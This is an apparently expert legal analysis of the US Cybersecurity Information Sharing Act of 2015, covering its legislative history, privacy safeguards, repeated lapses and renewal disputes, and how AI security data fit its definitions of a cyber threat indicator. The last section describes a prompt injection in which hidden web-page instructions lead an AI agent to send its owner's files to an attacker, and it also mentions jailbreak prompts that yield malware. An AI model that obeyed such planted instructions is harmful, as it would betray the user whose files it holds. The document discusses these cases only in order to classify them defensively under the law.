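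This gap matters more for AI developers as the government gains direct access to their models. The June executive order led to a voluntary framework for the most capable new models. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limits what agencies may do with flaws they find in a model before its release.

The bar also doesn't cover public statements. Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will defend its order by arguing that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to receiving the technology itself. It adds that Anthropic has often warned about foreign AI companies extracting its models' capabilities in this way. Commerce could quote those warnings against Anthropic. If Anthropic had instead described a distillation campaign in a report that qualified as an indicator, the Act would probably keep Commerce from using that report to justify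 the order.

It is also unclear whether the bar covers informal requests. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Such a request may not "regulate" anything, because the company is legally free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, such cooperation is voluntary in name only. A court might treat a request backed by an implied threat as regulation, but the company would have to prove the threat.

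§ 1504(d) protects indicators and defensive measures, but not necessarily the rest of a document that contains them. DHS and the Justice Department count much of a typical incident report as indicators, including when the break-in happened, how the attackers moved through the network, what they took and what the repairs cost. A customer list would probably not qualify, and neither would a memo on why managers put off fixing the storage system. Test results showing what the targeted model can do are also doubtful, unless they are necessary to describe the threat or the harm. The company should leave such material out of its report or send it separately under another form of protection, such as FOIA's exemption for confidential business information or the DHS programme for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.

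## How did Congress answer privacy objections to the Act?

Information that a company shares under the 2015 Act can reach prosecutors and intelligence agencies, and it may describe customers or employees who never agreed to the sharing. Privacy groups fought the Act and its predecessors on these grounds from 2012 to 2015. In response, Congress required companies to remove some personal information, made DHS the main entry point for shared information, limited how agencies may use the data, and ordered privacy guidelines and regular reviews. It also rejected stronger versions of some of these safeguards, one of them by two votes.

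### CISPA and the veto threats

Congress first considered bills specifically about cyber threat sharing in 2011 and 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House's bill was the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), sponsored by Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan. It would have let companies share threat information with one another and with the government, including intelligence agencies, and would have protected the companies from lawsuits.

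On 25 April 2012 the Obama administration threatened to veto the bill. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* objected that the bill did not require companies or agencies to minimise the personal information they shared. It also objected that companies could escape lawsuits over actions based on threat information even if those actions broke federal criminal law or caused deaths, and that the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as "an intelligence activity" when a civilian agency, DHS, should have the central role.

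The House passed CISPA the next day by 248 votes to 168, as the Congressional Record (2012) shows. Opponents had gathered more than a million signatures against it, according to Free Press' *House Votes to Pass CISPA Despite Major Opposition* (2012). The opponents included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Senate never took the bill up.

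Senators were working on their own broader bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, with provisions on information sharing. Its supporters twice tried and failed to end debate and bring it to a final vote. Cybersecurity disputes that year concerned not only privacy but also the minimum security standards that the White House wanted for critical infrastructure.

After Rogers reintroduced CISPA in 2013, the House Intelligence Committee removed a broad national security exception that had weakened the limits on government use. But a proposal that companies "make reasonable efforts" to delete identifying information failed 4 to 16, according to *House Passes H.R. 624*.

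That omission led to a second veto threat on 16 April. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013) welcomed the committee's changes but said that companies should have to take reasonable steps to remove irrelevant personal information, and that newly authorised sharing should enter the government through DHS. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, similarly warned in *White House Threatens to Veto CISPA Unless Privacy Protections Improved* (2013) that companies could disclose vast amounts of customer information to the NSA.

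The House passed the bill that week with enough votes to override a veto. Hogan Lovells' *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill Passes House with Veto-Proof Margins* describes several late privacy changes. They made DHS and the Justice Department the designated recipients, required the DHS inspector general to report each year on privacy, and added a clause stating that the bill did not authorise the government to target Americans for surveillance. The Senate again took no action.

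### The rival bills of 2014 and 2015

Two months later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. They showed that the agency had secretly collected data on millions of people, which made any new flow of data to the government harder to defend. When the Senate Intelligence Committee considered its own sharing bill on 8 July 2014, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall opposed it, saying the government had already "exploited loopholes to collect Americans' private information" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Udall Oppose Cybersecurity Bill Due to Lack of Privacy Protections*, 2014). The full Senate never voted on the bill.

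In March 2015 the committee approved a new version, the bill that became the 2015 Act, by 14 votes to 1, with only Wyden opposed. The ACLU called it "arguably much worse than CISPA". Its objections in *CISA Isn't About Cybersecurity, It's About Surveillance* included automatic NSA access to personal information, weak protections before sharing, and broad use by law enforcement.

In April, the House passed two competing bills and then combined them. The Protecting Cyber Networks Act, from the Intelligence Committee, passed 307 to 116 on 22 April. The National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act, from the Homeland Security Committee, gave DHS the leading role and passed 355 to 63 the next day. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2015) supported the DHS bill and said that sending data to a civilian agency would help protect privacy, but it called the liability protections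 too broad.

Most of the Senate's privacy debate took place on 27 October 2015, when senators voted on six amendments. All six failed (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Tuesday, October 27, 2015*, 2015).

| Sponsor | What the amendment would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Required companies to remove unrelated personal information "to the extent feasible" | 41–55 |
| Heller | Required agencies to remove personal information they reasonably believed was unrelated to a threat before sharing it | 47–49 |
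| Leahy | Removed the bill's FOIA exemption | 37–59 |
| Franken | Narrowed the definitions of a cybersecurity threat and a cyber threat indicator | 35–60 |
| Coons | Required DHS to review every indicator and remove certain personal information | 41–54 |
| Cotton | Let companies share directly with the FBI or Secret Service and keep full liability protection | 22–73 |

Five of these amendments would have increased privacy or public access. Senator Cotton's amendment would have weakened DHS's role, and it lost by the widest margin. The Senate then passed the bill 74 to 21.

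The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, argued that preventing attacks would protect privacy. Burr said in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015) that the bill would secure Americans' private information against foreign hackers. He also stressed that sharing was voluntary, so companies that disliked the bill could stay out. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among those that had declined to support it. Customers did not have the same choice, however, and Wyden pointed out in *Minority Views of Senator Ron Wyden* that a company could share its customers' information without their knowledge or consent.

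Congressional leaders put the Act's final text into a spending bill needed to keep the government open. They released it shortly after midnight on Wednesday 16 December. The House approved the bill on Friday by 316 to 113, according to The Intercept's *Last-Minute Budget Bill Allows New Privacy-Invading Surveillance in the Name of Cybersecurity* (2015), and President Obama signed it the same day.

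The December vote is poor evidence of what members thought about privacy, because they could vote against the sharing provisions only by voting against funding the government. Representative Zoe Lofgren did so, although she had voted for a sharing bill earlier in the year. In her office's *Lofgren Statement on Omnibus Appropriations Bill* (2015), she said the earlier bill had protected Americans' private information but the new provision would work as a surveillance tool.

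### What changed between CISPA and the final Act?

The final Act met several of the White House's objections to CISPA. It required companies to check indicators for unrelated personal information, and its liability shield was narrower than CISPA's, no longer covering every action a company might take because of a threat. The Act also made DHS the main entry point for shared data, limited how agencies could use that data, and required inspectors general to review the system every two years.

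New America's *Omnibus Funding Bill is a Privacy and Cybersecurity Failure* urged Obama to threaten a veto, as he had done with CISPA. By then he had prevailed on civilian control, but the final Act set a lower standard for removing personal information than the "reasonable steps" the White House wanted companies to take in 2013.

Senator Ron Wyden thought the final text was worse for privacy than the Senate's version. In *Wyden Votes 'No' on Harmful Cyber Bill and Weakening Oversight*, published by his office, he said it had "substantially fewer oversight and reporting provisions", so violations would be more likely to go unnoticed. The Act limits agencies to a list of uses, so The Intercept was wrong to go further and claim that the government could use the shared information "for any purpose".

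### Are the Act's definitions too broad?

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that "may result" in an unauthorised effort to harm a system or the information on it. Wyden argued that these words would encourage companies to share information that probably had nothing to do with an attack. Franken's amendment would have replaced "may" with "reasonably likely", but the Senate rejected it.

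The Act defines an indicator more narrowly than a threat, because an indicator includes only "necessary" information. An unusual login might count as a threat even if it later proves harmless, but that would not make the user's whole mailbox an indicator. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that the First Amendment protects.

Wyden was right that the Act sets a low bar for suspicion. But the necessity requirement limits how much a company can share once it suspects something, even if the company does not realise that the data is personal, so this requirement may protect privacy more than the Act's separate duty to remove personal information.

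### What personal information must a company remove?

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information "not directly related to a cybersecurity threat" that it "knows at the time of sharing" is personal information about a specific individual or identifies a specific individual. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or using software designed to remove such information. The Act does not define "personal information".

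Suppose an employee of an AI company receives an email carrying malware. The email addresses her by name and mentions her recent surgery, to make her more likely to open the attachment. To warn others, the company can usually share the sender's address, the subject line, the malicious link and the malware. It should remove the employee's name, her address and the reference to her surgery, but it could still warn that the attackers were using medical details to make their emails convincing.

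The malware file might also contain a patient's insurance number that the attackers stole from another victim. If the company reviews the file and does not know that the number is personal when it shares the file, it has not broken the rule. The first disclosure stays protected even if the company finds out the next day. But DHS and the Justice Department treat every transfer as a separate act of sharing, so the company would then have to remove the number before sending the file to anyone else.

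A company can share personal information that is directly related to the threat. If attackers take over one employee's account at a large corporation and use it to send malicious emails, other companies may need the exact address, because blocking every email from the corporation would stop too many genuine messages. In other cases a job description is enough, and the company can say that attackers targeted "senior management" without naming anyone.

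The removal duty does not expressly cover defensive measures, but the two departments encourage companies to remove unrelated personal information from them too. If a defensive measure contains an indicator, the company must remove such information from the indicator.

Wyden's amendment would have required companies to do more to protect privacy than the bill did. He told the Senate that companies should have to take "reasonable, affirmative steps" before handing over customers' information, and that the bill's standard amounted to "When in doubt, hand it over." The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and the conservative group FreedomWorks backed his amendment. Feinstein replied that companies understood what it meant to review data and remove personal information, but would not know what was "feasible" and might fear a lawsuit if they guessed wrong. The debate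 is in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015).

Her argument had some merit, because a court could examine a company's "reasonable" efforts long after the event, and that uncertainty might discourage sharing. But Senator Dean Heller, whose amendment applied a similar standard to federal agencies, pointed out that the House had already used "reasonably believes" for companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had praised the House bill six months earlier without objecting to those words, but it opposed similar wording in the Senate. The final Act kept the word "knows".

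Wyden also warned that a knowledge standard would discourage careful checking, since a company that looks less closely knows less. The Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to conduct a review or use a technical tool before sharing information. But it does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a quick look might be enough.

### Did sending data through DHS keep it from the NSA?

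Feinstein called the limit on direct sharing with intelligence and law enforcement agencies one of the bill's most important privacy protections. Information would go first to DHS, which would remove any remaining personal details before passing it on. She therefore opposed Cotton's amendment. She said an FBI investigation might take in whole databases and servers, far more than the bill allowed companies to share.

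Under this arrangement, a civilian agency receives the data first, but DHS must still pass it on to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. CISA officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they regularly share with both the NSA and the FBI. The ACLU's objection about automatic access was therefore largely correct, although Congress did add a filter.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Department of Justice's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Interim Guidelines* (2016) let agencies that receive data through the automated service assume that DHS has already removed unrelated personal information, so privacy depends heavily on how well that filter works. Coons's amendment would have required DHS to check every indicator, but his opponents feared that changes like this would slow sharing.

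The guidelines also set rules for agencies that hold the data. Before sharing an indicator, an agency must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. It may keep indicators only for a limited time. It must correct mistakes by notifying the organisation that distributed the data, which then alerts all recipients. If an agency wrongly shares personal information about a US citizen or permanent resident, it must notify that person. The departments must review the guidelines at least every two years and last updated them in April 2025.

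The rule on destroying data is looser than the rule on sharing it. Agencies must destroy personal information that they know is not directly related to any use the Act permits, and those uses go beyond cybersecurity. If an indicator included a bystander's bank details that were irrelevant to the attack but useful in an identity theft investigation, this rule would not require the agency to destroy them.

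### Can police use the data without a warrant?

Police normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of private messages from a provider. The ACLU objected that the bill would let a company hand over private information voluntarily and let the government use it in a criminal case without asking a judge. It was especially worried about whistleblowers, because the permitted uses included prosecutions under the Espionage Act.

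Congress answered with the list of permitted uses, but it kept espionage on the list and did not add a warrant requirement. In an April 2015 statement, the White House asked Congress to make clear that investigators could use shared information to pursue "appropriate crimes". The list rules out some prosecutions, but the ACLU's objection still applies to the crimes on it.

Wyden saw a double standard because the government could use shared information to prosecute an individual customer, but generally could not use it to regulate the company that had supplied it. The difference makes sense if the aim is to persuade companies to share, since companies, not their customers, decide whether to take part. But it leaves customers with weaker protection even though they have less control over the sharing.

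Wyden wanted people to be able to recover damages when the government broke the rules, as some similar bills had allowed. The Act does not expressly give them that right. It relies on audits, penalties for officials, and notices, which people receive only if an agency discovers that it has wrongly shared their information.

### What have the reviews found?

Inspectors general from the intelligence community and six departments have had to report jointly on the system every two years. For its part of the review covering 2023 and 2024, the DHS Office of Inspector General concluded in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that CISA's policies complied with the Act.

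CISA officials reported that nobody had sent them personal information unrelated to a threat, that they had received no notices about a failure to remove such information, and that the sharing had not harmed anyone's privacy or civil liberties. They said software flags possible personal information in the automated service and a person then reviews it. CISA's privacy office found personal information in its own checks, but said all of it was directly related to a threat.

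These answers came from the agency under review. The inspector general's staff checked whether CISA had correctly classified 34 unclassified indicators and defensive measures from the two years and shared them on time. The report describes no similar test for personal information. Auditors also asked 135 participants in the automated service for their views, but only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies.

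The absence of notices is more useful evidence, because participants can see the data and could report a problem. But the people whose information is in the data usually cannot do either. A customer whose details passed through the system would have little chance of finding out, because suppliers can stay anonymous and indicators are exempt from FOIA.

The number of participants in the service from outside the federal government also fell, from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but a single cybersecurity platform supplied 89 per cent of those in the public collection. A clean record with so few suppliers does not show how the safeguards would work if many more companies took part.

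CNAS argues that "a decade of practice has done much to put those concerns to rest". This is fair for one of the original fears, that companies would send the government large volumes of their customers' emails and financial records. The DHS review contains no sign of that, and the automated service's standard data fields make it less likely.

The claim is harder to support for the other objections. The review's privacy questions did not cover how often prosecutors used indicators, what the NSA did with those it received, or what companies send directly to one another, which never passes through the DHS filter. The record also comes mostly from technical data such as addresses and malware fingerprints, so it is weak evidence about the privacy risks of sharing customers' conversations with an AI model. DHS and the Justice Department advise companies to take particular care with messages that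 users write, because these are more likely to contain sensitive information.

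## Why does the Act keep expiring, and what have the lapses changed?

The 2015 Act keeps expiring because Congress gave it an end date and has since renewed it only through government funding bills, for a few months at a time. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because of a separate dispute over online speech. Under current law the Act expires again on 11 December 2026.

The Act has an end date because of the fight over privacy. According to Lawfare (2025), members of Congress were worried enough about the Act's powers in 2015 to make them temporary. They chose a term of about ten years, which ended on the same day as the government's funding.

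| Dates | In force at the time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | Yes | The original term ran out as a government shutdown began |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | No | The shutdown continued |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes | The law that reopened the government revived the Act |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | No | A partial shutdown began |
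| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Yes | A full-year spending law revived the Act again |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes | A stopgap funding law extended the Act before it ran out |

The second gap was largely a result of timing. The Senate passed the spending package on 30 January, the Act's last day, but with amendments (Digital Policy Alert, *Extension of Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 in Consolidated Appropriations Act*, 2026). The House therefore had to vote again, and President Trump did not sign the package until 3 February.

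Congress acted earlier the next time. In a July letter, trade associations asked House leaders to include an extension in the coming stopgap bill (American Fintech Council, 2026). Both chambers had approved one by 2 September, but it gave the Act only ten more weeks (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that the December deadline still stood on 23 November.

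### What happens legally when the Act expires?

When the Act expires, companies keep the protection they already have. Under the rule reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026), the Act "shall continue in effect" for actions it authorised before the end date and for information obtained through those actions.

Suppose that on 10 December an AI company emails CISA the address used in an attempted theft of its model weights, and the Act expires the next night. If a customer sues in March over that email, the court must still dismiss the case. CISA must also withhold the address from FOIA requesters, and the limits on what agencies may do with it still apply.

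The law is less clear if another company receives the address on 10 December and passes it on a week later. That company could argue that the Act still covers whatever it does with the address, because it received it while the Act was in force. But DHS and the Justice Department treat each transfer as a separate act of sharing, which would make the second transfer too late to be covered. A cautious company would assume that the second transfer is unprotected.

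Anything the AI company discovers and shares after the expiry falls under the older laws:

- No rule requires a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing. The company has to win under ordinary privacy, contract or negligence law.
- The antitrust exemption disappears, though the 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC still offers some comfort.
- An agency can withhold the data only under another FOIA exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, so the company may have to show that its report qualifies.
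- The Act no longer stops a regulator from using the report against the company.
- Giving the government a lawyer's analysis of the attack may waive privilege.

The Act's permission to monitor systems lapses too. A company can still scan its own network to protect itself, because the Wiretap Act has always allowed providers to do so. But a security firm that scans a client's email must rely on consent, and the lapsed Act no longer overrides state laws that require consent from everyone in a conversation.

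A long lapse would plausibly make cybersecurity services slower and more expensive, because they would require more consent forms and legal review. The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for these services "may collapse" without the Act's permissions, but that seems exaggerated. Companies sold such services before 2015, when they had to work around the same wiretap and privacy laws.

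Law firms have mostly given practical advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) advises companies to review their sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. Fein (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, similarly suggests deciding in advance which kinds of sharing should continue if the protections end. An AI company would find that decision easier for malware fingerprints than for anything containing users' messages.

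### Did the later extensions cover the gaps?

The Act did not protect a company that shared an indicator on 15 October 2025 at the time. Whether it protects that company now depends on whether the later renewals apply retroactively. The law firm Wiley thinks they do. Its note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 law as renewing the Act "retroactively from its original September 30, 2025 expiration". The note gives no reasons for this reading, but there are some in the statutes.

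Section 149 of the November 2025 law revived the Act by replacing its old end date with a new one, without mentioning the gap. Under section 119, however, the time the law covered "shall be considered to have begun on October 1, 2025". Section 125 supports reading section 119 as retroactive. It extended a special charge on people convicted of certain crimes, and Congress specified that, despite section 119, this extension "shall not apply retroactively". Congress would hardly have needed that exception unless it expected section 119 to make other extensions retroactive, and section 149 has no such exception.

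The February law changed the end date in the Act's text from "September 30, 2025" to "September 30, 2026". As amended, section 1510(a) made the Act effective for a single period from 18 December 2015 to the new date. Read literally, that period includes both lapses. The September stopgap appears to have kept this structure, since the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) only replaces the end date with 11 December.

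Someone suing over sharing during a gap could reasonably reply that moving an end date is not an especially clear way to make the protections retroactive. Courts generally presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress made that intention clear. During the 2025 shutdown, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have expressly made the liability protections retroactive. The plaintiff could argue that Congress could have used this wording and chose not to.

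That argument is weak, because Congress may have left the wording out for many reasons, including a belief that section 119 made it unnecessary. Wiley's reading is better, though a court could disagree. It is stronger for the first gap, where both section 119 and the amended end date support it, than for the three days in early 2026, where the main support is the amended date.

Sharing during the next lapse in the hope of a retroactive renewal would still be risky. Congress might not renew the Act at all, and section 125 shows that it can renew a law without making the renewal retroactive.

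### Why can't Congress agree on a longer renewal?

Few people in the dispute object to the sharing rules themselves. Members of both parties in both chambers support a long renewal, and the Trump administration's senior cyber officials have asked Congress for a plain extension. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

Paul wants Congress to adopt an amendment that would ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he would support a long renewal if Congress adopted it, and that his example of such pressure was sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters to threaten the company. His complaint comes from the Biden years, when the agency CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the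 2020 election. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech and said it had ended.

Peters has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which gives officials no power to ask a platform to remove a post. Paul's demand makes more sense as bargaining. The Trump administration says it has cracked down on the agency's disinformation work, but a later president could revive that work, and a statute would be harder to reverse. That may be a good reason to pass Paul's amendment, but it doesn't suggest that the 2015 Act is defective.

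Several proposals would renew the Act for about ten years:

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peters's first bill | Extend the Act unchanged through fiscal year 2035 | Blocked in the Senate |
| Peters's second bill | Extend it through fiscal year 2035, cover the 2025 lapse and rename the Act | Blocked in the Senate |
| Bill by Representative Andrew Garbarino | Extend it through 2035 with some changes and rename it | Approved unanimously in committee in 2025, with no vote by the full House |
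| House defence authorization bill (H.R. 8800) | Extend it for ten years | In the House version but not the Senate's |

The new names would end the confusion between the Act and the agency, which are both abbreviated CISA. Peters chose the "Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act". Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, chose a name abbreviated WIMWIG.

The defence bill is the most promising of the four because Congress has passed one every year for decades, usually around the end of the year. On 1 November, 35 business groups sent a letter asking the leaders of the two armed services committees to include the ten-year extension in the final version. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, led the letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce signed it. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have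 much less time to warn one another.

The same route failed a year earlier, when the compromise defence bill of late 2025 left the renewal out, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. Starks reports that Paul has objected to past attempts. If Congress finishes the current defence bill after 11 December, the Act will lapse unless another stopgap covers the interval.

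Paul may not lead the committee much longer. Roll Call reported before the November elections that he might move to lead another committee in January if Republicans kept the Senate. If Democrats won it, Peters could not take over, because he is retiring. It was unclear who would, but the committee's second most senior Democrat, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored Peters's first bill.

Congress has sensible alternatives to a ten-year term. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which companies exchange threat intelligence, wants Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a medium term and use the time to update it for AI. That would give companies several years of certainty without keeping the 2015 definitions until 2035. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could also remove the end date, though none of the four proposals would.

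### Did companies stop sharing?

Many people expected sharing to fall sharply, and one staffer forecast a drop of 80 to 90 per cent. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that, during the first lapse, officials, executives and security experts worried that businesses were already telling the government less about attacks. These were forecasts and worries rather than measurements of any change in sharing.

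In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, which does not fit the forecast, although he said the Act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. He is well placed to know, but mostly about companies committed enough to join an alliance for sharing threat information. He might not notice if a company quietly stopped emailing CISA.

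Both parts of his account are plausible. A company that has shared for years already has procedures, contracts and lawyers used to sharing, while one considering it for the first time needs approval for a new programme. In November 2026, that company's lawyers would have had to explain that the main legal protection might end within weeks. Many AI developers could be in that position, because some of the data they might share, such as signs of distillation, is data few companies have shared before.

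The counts in the DHS inspector general's 2025 report stop in 2024, before either lapse, but they are useful as a baseline. Non-federal participation in CISA's automated service had already fallen by about two-thirds since 2020, while the Act was fully in force, so a further fall in 2025 or 2026 would not prove that the lapses caused it.

The volume of indicators would be no better a test, because a single platform supplied so much of the service's public collection. If that platform had stopped sharing during a lapse, the collection would have shrunk by about as much as the staffer predicted, even if every other company had kept sharing as before.

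Budget cuts make the effect of the lapses harder to isolate. Daniel said that CISA was sending fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains a public database of software flaws, now adds detail to only some of the flaws. He blamed both changes on reduced staff and money. If a company received fewer government warnings in 2026, the cause may have been those cuts rather than the lapses.

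Supporters of renewal also point to what the Act achieved while it was in force. Wiley credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Wiley quotes an FBI official, Brett Leatherman, who praised phone companies for inviting FBI technical teams to help. His account is good evidence that cooperation works, but weaker evidence for the liability shield, because the shield generally does not cover sharing directly with the FBI.

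The inspectors general's next joint review may provide better data, since it should cover 2025 and 2026, including both lapses. But the Act requires these reviews, so a long lapse could put the next one in doubt.

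## Which AI security data count as a cyber threat indicator?

AI security data count as a cyber threat indicator if they are necessary to describe an attack on a computer system or a weakness in one. Evidence that someone tried to break into a developer's servers clearly qualifies, and so does most evidence that someone used a model to attack other people's systems. The definition does not cover evidence that someone used a model to plan a different kind of harm, such as a biological attack. Jailbreaks and distillation are the hardest cases, partly because Congress wrote the definitions in 2015 without mentioning AI.

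### What does the Act mean by a threat?

Most of the Act's definitions are in 6 U.S.C. § 650, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). Congress moved them there in December 2022 without changing the wording of the key terms, and § 1501 now refers to them.

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that could lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the information on it. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it, integrity means keeping it unaltered, and availability means keeping it usable.

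Section 650 relies on 44 U.S.C. § 3502 to define "information system". That definition covers any distinct set of resources organised to collect, process, use or share information. An AI company's servers fit it, as does a service through which customers send prompts to a model. The information that such systems store or process includes model weights, prompts and answers.

The threatened system can belong to someone other than the company that shares the information. If someone uses an AI model to write malware for an attack on a hospital, that person acts "through" the AI company's system, and the action may result in an attack on the hospital's system. Much model misuse data therefore describes a cybersecurity threat even when nobody is attacking the developer. An action can be a cybersecurity threat even if the attacker does not work for a government and the attack fails.

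The Act's definition requires a danger to a computer system or its information. Someone who asks a model for help with a bombing is acting through an information system, but the definition does not cover the request unless the plan involves attacking a computer.

### What kinds of information are on the list?

An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the items in § 650(5).

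| Category | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|
| (A) Malicious reconnaissance, meaning probing or watching a system to find its weaknesses | Repeated scans of the server that holds model weights |
| (B) A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | A technique for getting past the server's login check |
| (C) A security vulnerability | A flaw that lets one customer read another's conversations |
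| (D) A method of getting a legitimate user to help defeat a control without realising it | A fake login page that attackers sent to an engineer |
| (E) Malicious command and control, meaning a method of unauthorised remote access or use | The address of a machine that sends orders to malware on the company's network |
| (F) The actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen information | A statement that thieves copied part of a model's weights |
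| (G) Any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it | The hours at which the attackers usually work |
| (H) Any combination of these | A report on the whole break-in |

A "security control" is a management, operational or technical control that protects a system or its information against unauthorised efforts to harm it. A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a control. DHS and the Justice Department note that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, does not require any harm to a system. An AI company can therefore share information about a flaw that its own testers found, before any attacker has used it.

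Category (D) refers to a "user with legitimate access", which probably means a person. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an AI agent that reads the page might send its owner's files to the attacker. The agent has legitimate access and unwittingly helps the attacker, but a court might not call it a user. Category (B) is a safer basis for sharing information about the attack, because it covers any method of defeating a security control.

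Category (F) allows a company to describe the information attackers took, which is different from sharing a copy of it. In the departments' example, an engineering company tells others which types of files the attackers appear to have stolen. An AI company could likewise warn that attackers had taken training code or a month of customers' conversations.

Category (G), the catch-all, covers information only if its disclosure "is not otherwise prohibited by law". This condition matters because the Act normally overrides other laws that would forbid sharing an indicator. If the Stored Communications Act bars a company from disclosing a user's message, and the message fits only (G), the message is not an indicator and that prohibition still applies. A company that wants to share something from a conversation should therefore look for a more specific category.

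### How much detail is "necessary"?

The word "necessary" applies to every category, so a company reporting a genuine threat can still share too much about it. The Senate committee that wrote the bill said the definition limited sharing to attackers' techniques and malware, "not sensitive personal and business information" on victims' networks.

The departments say that a description of how a system normally runs may also be necessary to explain how an attacker got past its defences. For example, an AI company might report both a large transfer out of its weight server and the usual volume of traffic, since other companies could not otherwise tell that the transfer was abnormal.

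The Act does not specify how strictly to read "necessary". A sensible test is whether the detail helps the recipient recognise or stop the threat in a way that less revealing information would not. A stricter test, under which information is necessary only when no other description would do, might exclude an attacker's IP address, because the company could describe the attack without it. That reading cannot be right, since IP addresses are among the departments' standard examples of indicators.

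### What do the two exclusions leave out?

**Protected speech.** An action is not a cybersecurity threat if the First Amendment protects it. The amendment probably protects a student who asks a model how a famous virus spread, or a journalist who asks it to explain a ransomware gang's methods. It does not protect breaking into a server, even if the intruder does it by typing words. A foreign hacking group would struggle to use this exclusion, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

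Many requests to an AI model could come from either a student or an attacker. A question about how to scan a network is weak evidence of a threat by itself. The evidence is much stronger if the user then pastes a real company's IP addresses and asks which machines are easiest to break into. An AI company should be able to explain what, beyond the topic of the conversation, made it suspect an attack.

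An action is also not a cybersecurity threat if it "solely" breaks a consumer term of service or a consumer licence. Someone who lets a friend use a personal chatbot subscription may break the terms, but the company cannot report the friend as a threat for that reason alone. The exclusion is narrow because of the word "solely". DHS and the Justice Department note that many terms of service prohibit actions that are also cybersecurity threats, and these still count. For example, a user who breaks the terms by writing malware for an attack is a threat because of the attack.

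Neither § 650 nor § 1501 defines "consumer". In ordinary legal usage, a consumer buys something for personal or household use, so the terms a business accepts when it buys API access are probably not consumer terms. Even if the exclusion for violations of consumer terms does not apply, breaking business terms is not automatically a threat, because the exclusion only removes actions from the definition of a threat. For example, a business customer that pays its bill late has broken the contract without threatening any system.

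Both exclusions appear only in the definition of a threat, not in the definition of a vulnerability. If a researcher publishes an article about a flaw that exposes customers' conversations, the article may be protected speech, but the flaw is still a vulnerability, and the AI company can share information about it as an indicator.

### A worked example with 400 accounts

Suppose an AI company discovers a state-linked group using 400 accounts. The group uses some to write malware for attacks on electricity companies, and others to collect the model's answers and train a rival model. It is also using a login stolen from an employee to probe a server that holds the company's model weights. In one account, a user has written a plan for a biological weapon. The company wants to help others defend their systems, so it has the cybersecurity purpose that the Act requires.

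| Data | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses used to probe the server | Clearly covered | They identify malicious reconnaissance |
| The stolen login | Clearly covered, usually without the password | It is part of a method of defeating a security control |
| Log entries showing attempts to reach the weights | Clearly covered | They describe the attack on the server |
| Malware that the model wrote | Clearly covered | It is a tool for attacking other systems |
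| The jailbreak prompt that produced the malware | Arguable, but probably covered | The model's safeguard may be a security control |
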